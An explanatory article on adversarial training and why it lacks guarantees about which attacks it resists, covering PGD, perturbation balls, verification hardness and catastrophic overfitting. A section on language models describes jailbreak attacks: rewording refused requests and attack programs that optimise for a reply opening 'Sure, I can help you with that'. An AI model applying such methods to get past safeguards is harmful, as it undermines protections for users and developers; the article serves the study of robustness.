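# Why adversarial training defences lack clear guarantees about which classes of attack they resist

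## What does adversarial training do, and what would a guarantee about it say?

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an algorithm searches for inputs that the model gets wrong and adds them to the training data with the correct answers. The method began with image classifiers, and developers now apply it to language models too. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists it among three families of defence that have withstood stronger attacks where many others failed. Unlike the other two, randomised smoothing and formal verification, adversarial training comes with no proof of what it resists, and its users can seldom say exactly which attacks the finished model will withstand.

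Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker chooses to make a model fail. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Christian Szegedy and six co-authors, introduced the term. They found that a change too small for the eye to notice could alter an image classifier's prediction, and that the altered image often fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of two pictures of a panda that look the same to people, only one of which the classifier labels correctly.

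A mathematical analysis must specify the perturbation set U(x), which is the set of altered versions of an input x that the attacker may use. In most work on images, U(x) is an ℓp ball, which contains all inputs within a fixed distance ε of x, where p specifies how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes. An ℓ∞ ball therefore lets the attacker alter every pixel slightly, while an ℓ1 ball of moderate size lets the attacker concentrate the whole change in a few pixels.

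The main attraction of these balls is convenience. Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that an image close enough to a labelled one can inherit its label, so nobody has to label attack images by hand. He calls the resulting contest a toy game, useful for basic research but remote from most real attacks. Classes of attacks can be defined in other ways, but the theory of adversarial training developed around this one.

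### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training picks the weights θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss measures how wrong the model is on an image x with label y. Robust risk is the same average after an attacker has replaced every image with its worst allowed version. Adversarial training tries to minimise it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in U(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

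Here D is the distribution the images come from. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, called the inner maximisation, and the minimum outside is the defender's. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this objective standard, along with a search method called projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of training goes as follows.

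1. Draw a batch of images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and, for each image, start from a random point in U(x). Then repeat the update $x^{t+1} = \Pi_{U(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$. The gradient shows how the loss responds to each pixel, the sign turns this into a move of size α up or down, and the projection Π pulls the result back into U(x) if it has strayed outside.
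3. Update the weights by an ordinary gradient step, with the images from step 2 in place of the originals.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and ran 40 search steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, they allowed changes of up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and ran 7 steps of size 2.

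The third step needs justification because the worst image changes whenever the weights do. The justification comes from Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation. Under suitable conditions, the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient of the function at the point where the maximum occurs, so one can find the worst image first and then differentiate as if it were fixed. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues acknowledge in their 2018 lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, that the theorem does not directly apply to deep networks, whose loss is not convex. The search also finds only an approximate maximum. The support for using the method anyway is empirical, since the loss on adversarial images falls steadily during training.

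### From one gradient step to robust optimisation

The first practical version used a much weaker search. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of full size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Unlike earlier searches, it was fast enough to run throughout training. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, a network without adversarial training misclassified 89.4% of the images that this attack produced. Training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images reduced this error to 17.9%. Two control networks trained on random noise of the same maximum size still had errors of 86.2% and 90.4%, so random sampling from the ball gave almost no protection and the improvement came from the search.

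The 17.9%, however, is the error rate against the same one-step attack that the training used. Goodfellow later wrote that attacks using more computation could break the model. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) extended the method to ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, and reported robustness to single-step attacks. They also found that some trained models scored better on attacked images than on clean ones, an effect they named label leaking. It arises because the attack uses the true label to compute its step, and the model can learn to predict the label from the pattern the step leaves.

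*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), by Florian Tramèr and co-authors, identified a more general problem with training that measures loss only at the point a single step reaches. That loss can become small because the model has become robust throughout the ball, or because the single step now lands somewhere harmless while much worse points remain elsewhere in the ball. Tramèr and his co-authors found evidence of the second outcome when one-step attacks on the trained models produced images that even undefended models classified easily.

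In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) had already described the procedure as robust optimisation, with alternating minimisation and maximisation. Mądry and colleagues combined that view with the stronger multi-step search and concluded that the objective made it possible to be precise about "the broad class of attacks we want to be resistant to", as opposed to a list of known attacks. The reasoning is that if the loss is small at every point of U(x), then no point of U(x) fools the model, whatever algorithm the attacker uses to look for one.

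This is correct, but training only measures the loss at the points where PGD stops. To address this gap, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images per dataset. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find points with much higher loss than PGD does, but acknowledged that isolated points with far higher loss might still exist. The paper's definition therefore covers every point in the ball, while its experiments provide evidence only about attacks that rely on gradients.

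The results also fall well short of the condition "small at every point". The CIFAR10 network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, but only 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. On MNIST, accuracy was 93.2% against 40 steps from one start and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starts. Each of these accuracies under attack is only an upper bound on accuracy against the best attack inside the ball, since a better search may find successful attacks that these missed. A given network may also be unable to reach a low value of the objective. Small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every image.

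### The form of a guarantee

A complete guarantee for a classifier f would look something like this:

> With confidence at least 1 − γ, for at least a fraction 1 − η of inputs (x, y) drawn from D, f(x′) = y for every x′ in U(x) that an attacker in the class A can find.

A guarantee has to specify four things. The first is the inputs it covers, which might be a single photograph or a share of everything that D produces. A proof about one photograph does not extend to any other. The second is the perturbations, which U(x) defines.

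The class A is the part people most often leave vague. Its definition has to specify what the attackers know, what they can compute and when they act. Goodfellow's lecture emphasises the order of moves. If the attacker goes first, the defender can train on the attack and usually wins, but if the defender goes first and the attacker adapts, the problem becomes extremely difficult. He gives this as the main reason it remains unsolved. A proof that covers every point of U(x) makes these details irrelevant, because A can then include every attacker.

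Finally, probability enters the guarantee twice. The share 1 − η allows for inputs on which the model is not robust. The confidence 1 − γ allows for error in estimating that share from a finite sample or with a randomised procedure. A proof about one input and a deterministic model needs neither term.

A heuristic defence does well in tests but has no proof behind it, and adversarial training with PGD is the leading example. The set of perturbations searched during training, U(x), is only the set the defence aims to resist. Test results give an average over test images, which doesn't show whether a new image is safe, and they cover only the attacks the evaluators ran. A test set does support a probability statement about those attacks, so one can say with some confidence that about 46% of CIFAR10 images survive 20 steps of PGD. But a guarantee needs a value of η below 1 that provably holds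 against every attacker in the ball, since η = 1 would guarantee nothing, and adversarial training doesn't provide one. NIST calls the design of such defences "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process" and says that a defence's effectiveness depends on unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones.

### A classifier for which the answer is exact

For a linear classifier, every part of the guarantee can be worked out by hand. Suppose the classifier computes a score w·x + b, with weights w = (1, −2, 0.5), and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. Suppose also that an input of the positive class has a score of 1.2. This score is the margin, the amount an attacker has to remove to change the prediction. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ.

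The first example is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3. The attacker lowers the score most by moving every coordinate 0.3 against the sign of its weight, so δ = (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3). This lowers the score by 0.3 × (1 + 2 + 0.5) = 1.05, leaving 0.15, so no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction.

Within an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.6, the perturbation that lowers the score most points directly opposite the weight vector, whose length is √5.25 ≈ 2.291. This perturbation is δ ≈ (−0.262, 0.524, −0.131). It lowers the score by 0.6 × 2.291 ≈ 1.375, to −0.175, which flips the prediction.

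In this case the first ball lies inside the second, since its corners are only about 0.52 from the centre, so the proof for the first ball doesn't cover the extra points in the second. But neither norm is harder to defend against in general. The same input is safe in an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 and unsafe in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.4. The exact limits on the radius are 1.2/3.5 ≈ 0.343 for ℓ∞ and 1.2/2.291 ≈ 0.524 for ℓ2. The harmful perturbations are exactly those δ for which w·δ is −1.2 or lower, which all lie on one side of a plane. The input is therefore safe from any class of attacks whose perturbations all lie on the other side.

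Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, state that the worst perturbation of size ε lowers a linear classifier's margin by ε times the dual norm of the weights, which is the ℓ1 norm when the attacker has an ℓ∞ ball and the ℓ2 norm when the attacker has an ℓ2 ball. Adversarial training of a linear classifier therefore needs no search for the worst perturbation, because one can subtract that quantity from every margin and train as usual. The choice of ball also affects the trained model. In linear regression, training against ℓ∞ perturbations tends to set many weights to zero, while the ℓ2 version behaves more like ridge regression, which shrinks weights without eliminating them.

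The rule also explains how tiny changes can cause large errors. If an image has n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m, an ℓ∞ attacker can move the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and his co-authors tried this attack on a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s in MNIST with a 1.6% error rate. At ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%.

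This calculation does not work for a deep network. Most deep networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network is linear and the rule above holds. But many units may switch across a whole ball, and each combination of states gives a linear function with its own weights. If k units can switch, there are up to 2^k combinations to check, and the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues has 1,024 units in just one layer. Many of the combinations never occur inside a given ball, but working out which ones do is part of the difficulty.

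*Reluplex* (2017) included a proof that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the resulting choice between complete and incomplete verifiers. A complete verifier always reaches an answer given enough time, but it may have to split the problem into exponentially many cases. An incomplete verifier runs in polynomial time on a looser approximation of the network, but it sometimes returns "unknown". Certified defences build on such methods. PGD, which is neither kind of verifier, follows the gradient from one linear piece to the next and can stop on a piece that does not contain the worst-case perturbation.

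## What can "a class of attacks" mean?

A verifier or a training algorithm can only check perturbations that somebody has specified. For an ℓ∞ ball, the specification is a single number, ε. But people who ask which attacks a model resists usually mean attacks that are harder to specify, such as a sticker on a road sign or a request that a chatbot refuses until the user rewords it.

Researchers define a class of attacks in four main ways: by the inputs an attacker may submit, the procedure the attacker follows, the effect on people who see the input, or the outcome the attacker obtains. A definition is useful for adversarial training if someone can check whether a given attack belongs to the class, an algorithm can search the class during training, and the class contains what real attackers do. None of the four meets all these conditions well, and classes that are easier to search generally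 have less to do with real attacks.

### Classes defined by allowed inputs

Anyone with the original and altered images can easily check whether the altered one is in an ℓp ball around the original, by subtracting one from the other and measuring the difference. "All rotations of up to 30 degrees" is just as precise, though it is a very different set.

How to search such a set depends on its shape. PGD works well on pixel balls, but *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) found that gradient steps did poorly on rotations and translations. The loss had many local maxima, and on MNIST it had large flat regions where the gradient gave no direction. Three numbers (an angle and two shifts) describe each transformation, so one can try a grid of them instead. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019)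 used 5 shifts in each direction and 31 angles, which makes 775 versions of each image. A finer grid of 7,500 lowered accuracy only slightly more. Grid search is infeasible for a pixel ball, since even two values per pixel would give 2^784 versions of one MNIST digit.

The gradient problem persists in recent work. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) tested a vision system on camera rolls of up to 30 degrees either way, like those turbulence causes in an aircraft. A strong gradient attack did no better than random guessing, while a global search found worse cases at every range of angles.

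The main weakness of these classes is their limited coverage. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) estimates how many images lie inside the usual ℓ∞ balls around the ImageNet test set. Each pixel may take about 32 of its 256 values, so the balls together hold less than one in 10^4494 of all images of that size. Most of the other images are noise that no attacker would use, so the count by itself is weak evidence. The more practical problem is that nobody knows how to define the sets that matter mathematically. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) mentions adversarial stickers, fake eyeglasses and 3D-printed objects as attacks that are hard even to specify.

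### Classes defined by the attacker's procedure

A developer can instead say that a model resists 20-step PGD, any attack that makes at most 10,000 queries, or any attack that runs on a given amount of computing power. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) similarly describes attackers by what they know, what constraints they face and how much computation they need.

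When a class is defined by the attacker's procedure or query budget, whether an attack belongs to it depends on how the attacker made the input, which can't be determined from the input alone. An evaluator can count the queries in a log, but a defender looking at an uploaded photograph usually can't tell how many were made. If the class contains a single named procedure, searching it during training is trivial, since training can run that procedure. Searching the class of "any attack with 10,000 queries" is impossible in practice, because it includes algorithms nobody has written yet.

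The named procedures also cover little of what a determined attacker would do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains that the order of moves matters because a procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can learn, while an attacker who adapts to the model does not.

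Brown and his co-authors built a deliberately silly defence to make this point. It adds a little random noise to each image and reports only 0 or 1, without a probability. This completely stopped two attacks that search inside balls. The noise keeps moving the decision boundary that one attack follows, and the 0-or-1 answers hide the small changes in probability that the other uses to estimate a gradient. The defence did not remove the adversarial examples, and it had no effect on the third attack, a grid search over rotations and translations, which tries every option on its list whatever the model does.

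A classifier can therefore resist every run of PGD inside a ball and still fail at a point of that ball. Consider a correctly classified input at the origin with ten coordinates, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 around it, and a classifier that is right whenever this score is positive:

$$s(x) = 1 - 200\,\max\big(0,\; 0.01 - \max_i |x_i - 0.2|\big)$$

A small ReLU network can compute this function exactly. The score is 1 nearly everywhere in the ball but drops to −1 at the point where all ten coordinates equal 0.2. The gradient is nonzero only inside a cube of side 0.02 around that point, so PGD can't move unless it starts there. A random start lands in the cube with probability $(0.02/0.6)^{10}$, or about 2 in 10^15. A million restarts would almost certainly all miss the failure, however many steps each one took, although someone reading the formula would find it at once.

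Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that real defences can have the same gap, defeating gradient-based attacks without shrinking the set of adversarial perturbations.

### Classes defined by the effect on people

Many papers on image attacks describe their class as changes that people don't notice. A broader class includes any change, however obvious, that leaves the true label intact. A moustache drawn on a portrait belongs only to the broader class.

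When researchers have asked people to judge images, ℓp balls have turned out to be a poor substitute for human judgement. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports three online studies with 399 participants. Separate groups labelled original images, ordinary adversarial examples, and images altered to mislead people as well as the network, within distance limits similar to those in earlier attack papers. When about 4% of the pixels in a digit had been changed, people labelled it correctly only 3% of the time. A small ℓp distance therefore doesn't guarantee that two images look alike, and images that look alike can be far apart. Slightly rotating or shifting a colour photograph changed at least 3,010 of its 3,072 pixel values, though people would consider it the same picture.

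Because of this mismatch, a valid certificate can guarantee a wrong answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for changes inside the ball that alter the true label but not the model's answer. They studied an MNIST model with a proof that, for 87% of test images, its prediction is correct and no ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4 alters it. The model agreed with human labellers on only 60% of images that an automated method had altered within that limit, and on 12% of images altered by hand, which is about chance level. The proof was sound, but the ball contained pictures of other digits. Even at the radius of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used, the automated method changed people's answer for 21% of the images tested.

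A better distance would help, but Tramèr and his co-authors show that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a distance always placed two inputs with the same true label closer together than two inputs with different labels, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every input, by giving it the label of the nearest example. This result applies only to a distance that gets every comparison right, so it doesn't rule out a rough one that works for modest changes.

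Searching these classes is also difficult because it requires human judgements. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) included those judgements in the search and found that it converged within a few iterations. That is practical for an attacker who wants a handful of images, but adversarial training would need millions of judgements because it repeats the search for every image on every pass through the data. The usual workaround is to train against a learned perceptual distance, which replaces the human judges with another neural network that an attacker may also be able to fool.

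How well the class covers real attacks depends on whom the attackers have to deceive. Gilmer and colleagues describe a group trying to get past both a face-recognition camera and a security guard. Its members need disguises that look like ordinary faces, but nobody will compare those faces with an original.

### Classes defined by the outcome

For language models, people usually care about the class of all prompts that elicit a forbidden answer. This class covers real attacks almost by definition, since the attacker wants a forbidden answer.

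Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why this class has no equivalent of the ball. If someone replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and the classifier labels it "dog", the classifier is correct, so an image attack needs a limit on how far the attacker can move from the original. But a chatbot should never give a forbidden answer, whatever the prompt, so the attacker needs no original prompt from which to measure a distance.

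To check whether a prompt belongs to the class, one has to run it and judge the answer. Researchers mostly leave that judgement to another language model, which makes mistakes and can itself be attacked. People without the right expertise also struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Deciding what counts as harmful is difficult too. The definition even includes trivial cases. Rando and colleagues note that a prompt asking the model to repeat a harmful passage the user has already typed would count, though it reveals no meaningful weakness.

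If a prompt belongs to the class only when it succeeds, then the class is empty for a perfectly robust model. "The model resists all such attacks" then means that no possible text makes the model produce a forbidden answer.

Nobody can search every possible prompt for the ones that produce harmful answers. Text is discrete, so gradients give less guidance than they do for pixels, and harmfulness is not a function that an algorithm can maximise. Attack programs often maximise a stand-in, such as the probability that the answer opens with a phrase like "Sure, I can help you with that". Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find stronger attacks than automated methods do, and they list training on known successful attacks among the existing defences. A developer who trains this way may state the goal as an outcome, but the training covers only the inputs that certain procedures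 found.

### A sticker and a paraphrase

The choice of definition decides whether these two ordinary attacks count at all.

| Class defined by | Sticker on a stop sign | Reworded request to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed inputs | Outside any small ℓ∞ ball. Inside a class that allows any change to a few hundred pixels, if the sticker is small enough in the image. | Hard to place. Swapping "treat" for "cause" in a question about poisoning changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may share no words with the original. |
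| Procedure | Inside only if the definition includes that way of designing, printing and photographing stickers. | Inside if the named rewriting program produced it, outside if a person thought of the same words. |
| Effect on people | Everyone notices the sticker, and everyone still sees a stop sign. | Most readers recognise the same request, but they may disagree about vaguer versions. |
| Outcome | Inside if the car fails to stop. | Inside if the model gives the forbidden answer. |

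The outcome definition includes the sticker, but it also includes attacks that no image classifier could resist. Gilmer and colleagues observe that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. A classifier can't recognise a sign that isn't visible, so a car has to cope with missing signs by other means. Once it can, a misread sign is also less dangerous.

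### Do small-norm classes matter?

Gilmer and colleagues used cases like this to challenge most of the research on defences. They sorted attackers by how much freedom they have. The most restricted attackers must make an undetectable change to an input they did not choose. Others may change that input visibly if its content survives. A third group may create any input that doesn't look suspicious, a fourth may create any input that carries a particular content, and the last may submit anything. Gilmer and colleagues found plausible targets for every level except the most restricted. A pirate streaming a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but viewers will put up with a cropped picture. Spammers compose their messages from scratch, and malware authors can rewrite their code as long as it still does its job. Yet well over fifty recent papers on defences assumed that the attacker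 makes a small ℓp change to a randomly drawn input.

They also pointed to an attack that involves no perturbation. An attacker who can choose which images to submit can try ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. The CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies 12.7% of clean test images, so the attack would take about eight attempts on average. Many defences raise the error rate on clean images, which makes this attack easier.

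Their experiment used the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, at the time the best defence against such changes. They left each digit and its immediate surroundings alone and let the attacker change the rest of the background freely. Accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a random line across the image, needed a median of 6 queries to find an error. Training against a larger ℓ∞ ball would not have fixed this, because these changes are so big in every ℓp distance that a ball containing them would also contain images of other digits.

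The best-known reply came from Carlini and colleagues, including Mądry and Goodfellow. They agreed that the ℓp class is "highly limited" and doesn't match real threats. But they argued that a model that fails against small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, so resisting those changes is a necessary first step. They also valued the precision of the ℓp class, because an experiment can refute a claim about a defined class. If a defence is claimed to resist ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example outside that limit may be useful to know about, but it doesn't refute the claim.

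Goodfellow also co-authored the critique and added his own dissents to it. He valued the ball only as a way to label more inputs, so he wanted ε to be as large as possible without changing the class. In his 2018 lecture, he said he had hoped that something simple would solve the toy game and also work on inputs outside the ball. Instead, the best results came from optimising the test score directly, and the resulting defences did not generalise outside the ball.

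The argument from necessity holds if the attacker controls individual pixels, which someone placing a sticker does not, and if the ball is small enough that no point in it changes the true label. A defence that fails inside the ball then also fails against anyone who may make content-preserving changes, so the ball is a good test for rejecting defences. This doesn't show that training on the ball helps a model resist the wider class, and the background experiment is evidence against that. The two sides largely agreed on what to do. Gilmer and colleagues did not object to studying small perturbations as basic research, and mainly wanted researchers to stop presenting it as security.

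Rando and colleagues describe the necessary step, robustness to small ℓp perturbations, as still largely unsolved. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* renews the case for a test bed, this time for language models.

### A contest without a norm limit

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which a model had to tell birds from bicycles. They intended it to give researchers a precise task that did not limit attacks to a ball around an original image. Attackers would have full access to the model and could submit any image that unambiguously showed a bird or a bicycle, as judged unanimously by at least three people. The judges' instructions required a real bird or bicycle that was completely visible and filled at least half of the picture, so even this "unrestricted" class of attacks needed rules about what belonged to it.

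The model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or decline to answer. To stop it from always declining, the rules required correct answers on 80% of a private set of clean images. A single confident mistake would break a defence, and the first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize pool. These rules provided a workable way to check whether an attack belonged to the outcome class, and left the search for attacks to people with an incentive to do it well. But the task had to be limited to two categories, and survival would have shown only that nobody had found a mistake in 90 days.

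Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks: 1,000 images from a search in an ℓ∞ ball, 1,000 from a grid of rotations and translations, and 100 from a search for small ℓ2 changes. They expected many "uninteresting defenses" to beat only these attacks, so they wanted a second phase with live attackers. According to the leaderboard in the project's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, an ordinary ImageNet network scored 92.2% on the rotations and translations but only 1.6% and 4.0% on the other two attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted an adversarially trained model that scored 100% on all three. The scoring let each model abstain on a fifth of the images.

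A status note from April 2020, preserved by the software index Ecosyste.ms, said that the organisers were verifying this entry and preparing to launch the full contest, but there is no sign that they did. As of December 2025, the code of *unrestricted adversarial examples* had last changed in September 2020. A later competition, *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), also permitted large and visible changes, but it asked entrants to improve attacks rather than defences. The perfect score from 2019 therefore concerns 2,100 images from three known procedures, and the model was never tested against the open-ended attackers for whom Brown and colleagues had designed the contest.

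## Does the training secure even the class it was aimed at?

Adversarial training still does not secure models against attacks within small ℓ∞ balls, the class that researchers have worked on most. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the top scores as of July 2026. The best CIFAR10 model classified 75.28% of test images correctly when each pixel could change by up to 8/255 of its range, and the best ImageNet model classified 62.12% correctly with changes of up to 4/255. Both models date from 2024, as does the newest entry on the leaderboard.

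These scores are a large improvement on the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for CIFAR10 in 2017, which was measured under a weaker attack. But AutoAttack still makes the models misclassify many images they otherwise get right, about 18 in every 100 test images on CIFAR10 and 17 in 100 on ImageNet. The scores are also upper bounds on robustness, so RobustBench's organisers invite stronger attacks, including ones designed for a particular model.

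Sometimes training fails to bring the loss down, and the developer can see this. Two other problems don't show up in the training loss. PGD may miss the worst points around the training images, which leaves a search gap between the loss it finds and the true maximum. The model may also be robust around the training images but fail around new ones, which is a generalisation gap.

### The search gap

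Every point that PGD visits lies in the ball, so the loss it finds can't exceed the maximum there. Adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst loss, and the true maximum can stay high while that bound falls.

A case with a single input number x shows how. Suppose the original input is x = 0, the attacker may move it anywhere in [−1, 1], and the classifier is right as long as this margin is positive:

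$$m(x) = 1 - 10\,\max(0,\; x - 0.8)$$

The margin is 1 up to x = 0.8, then drops steeply, crossing zero at x = 0.9 and reaching −1 at x = 1. The gradient is zero at the starting point, so PGD never moves, however many steps it takes, and returns a margin of 1. Training on that result would not correct the failure at x = 1.

Random restarts help here. The sloped part covers 0.2 of an interval of length 2, so a uniformly random start lands on it with probability 0.1, and the gradient then leads PGD to x = 1. Ten restarts all miss it with probability 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35, and 44 are needed to bring that probability below 1%. With more coordinates, the search can require an impractical amount of computation, as it did for the ten-coordinate classifier described earlier.

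A nonzero gradient can also send the search in the wrong direction. With a slight tilt added, the margin becomes 1 + 0.1x − 10·max(0, x − 0.8). At x = 0 it now decreases to the left, so PGD started there moves to x = −1 and returns 0.9. The true minimum is −0.9, at x = 1.

Researchers call both effects gradient masking. The failures remain, but the gradients near the starting point no longer lead to them. Evaluators have since broken many defences that depended on masking. Adversarial training can also produce it by itself, as the one-step results of Tramèr and his co-authors suggested.

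### The collapse of single-step training

The clearest cases come from training with a one-step search, which takes far less computation than PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR10 networks with several versions of the fast gradient sign method, all aimed at the same ball of radius 8/255, and then attacked each network with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

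| Search used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The 46% network and the ones that scored zero share a perturbation set and a training objective, so nobody could tell them apart from those alone. They differ in a detail of the search. Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. A shortage of data can't explain it, because accuracy under PGD fell to zero even on the training images. Their tentative explanation is that the failed versions change each pixel by either nothing or the full 8/255, so the network never trains on anything in between.

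*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the effect as overfitting to the weaker attack rather than to the training data. Around epoch 13 of its CIFAR10 run (an epoch is one pass through the training data), accuracy suddenly dropped under ten-step PGD and rose under the one-step attack. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes this to gradient masking.

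Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse within a single epoch, during which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%. Checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the fall took only about 75 batches. Pan also compared the directions of the one-step attack and PGD using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, the cosine fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the one-step attack used in training no longer pointed in a useful direction. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over the same interval because the network was in effect training on clean images.

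A slightly stronger attack would not have revealed the problem. After the collapse, the model's robust accuracy was still 86% against three-step PGD, while ten-step PGD thoroughly defeated it.

Pan also examined why training does not repair the damage. On a straight line through weight space from a robust model to a collapsed one, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69–77%. The loss is therefore too flat along this line for its gradient to push the weights back. Pan's remedy keeps a running average of the weights, which drifts more slowly, and resets the model to that average when the model's accuracy under PGD drops on held-out images. The training method to which Pan added these resets had collapsed in half of its CIFAR10 runs, but never collapsed with them. However, the remedy relies on ten-step PGD to detect that the one-step attack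 has stopped working, so it would miss a collapse that doesn't lower accuracy under ten-step PGD.

### Why nobody simply checks the whole ball

An exact check would close the search gap. For the one-number example, it takes two lines of algebra. The function contains one ReLU unit, max(0, x − 0.8), which is either off or on. When it is off, the margin is 1. When it is on, the margin is 9 − 10x for x between 0.8 and 1, which reaches its lowest value, −1, at x = 1. But the number of cases can double with each additional unit, and the general problem, as noted earlier, is NP-complete.

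The proof by Guy Katz and his co-authors in *Reluplex* translates logic puzzles into networks, and a simple version of the idea shows why a shortcut is unlikely. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, consists of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Researchers know of no algorithm that always solves it quickly. Let each variable be an input x_i between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and let the perturbation set be the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5. Then define the score

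$$s(x) = \sum_{\text{clauses}} \max(0,\; 1 - a - b - c) \;+\; \sum_i \min(x_i,\; 1 - x_i) \;-\; \tfrac12$$

where a, b and c are the three terms of a clause, with x_i standing for a variable and 1 − x_i for its negation. ReLU units can compute all of this, since min(x, 1 − x) equals x − max(0, 2x − 1) on this range. At the centre of the ball every term is 0.5, so the first sum is zero. With three or more variables the second sum is at least 1.5, which makes the score positive.

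If the puzzle has a solution, both sums are zero there, so the score is −0.5 and the solution is an adversarial example. If it has no solution, every choice of zeros and ones violates at least one clause, which adds 1 to the first sum. In-between values don't help the attacker. Rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 still leaves some clause violated, and moving that clause's three variables away from their rounded values adds at least as much to the second sum as it takes off the clause's term. The two sums therefore always total at least 1, and the score never falls below 0.5. An adversarial example exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast exact verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Running the network on a proposed adversarial example is enough to check it, so the problem is also in NP, which makes it NP-complete.

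This applies to the hardest networks, and some small ones can be checked exactly. Wong and colleagues checked two MNIST networks with mixed-integer programming, which handles the on and off cases systematically. Both networks had been trained against changes of up to 0.3. For changes of up to 0.1, the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy was 97.66% when measured with PGD and 96.7% when measured exactly, so PGD had missed failures on about one image in a hundred. The figures for the network trained with a one-step attack were similar, at 97.53% and 96.8%.

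The check was not feasible at 0.3, the radius used in training, because the program was too large to solve in a reasonable time. There is therefore no exact figure to compare with the 89.90% and 88.77% obtained with PGD. Networks trained on anything larger than MNIST could not be checked for the same reason. Certified defences avoid this problem by proving looser bounds.

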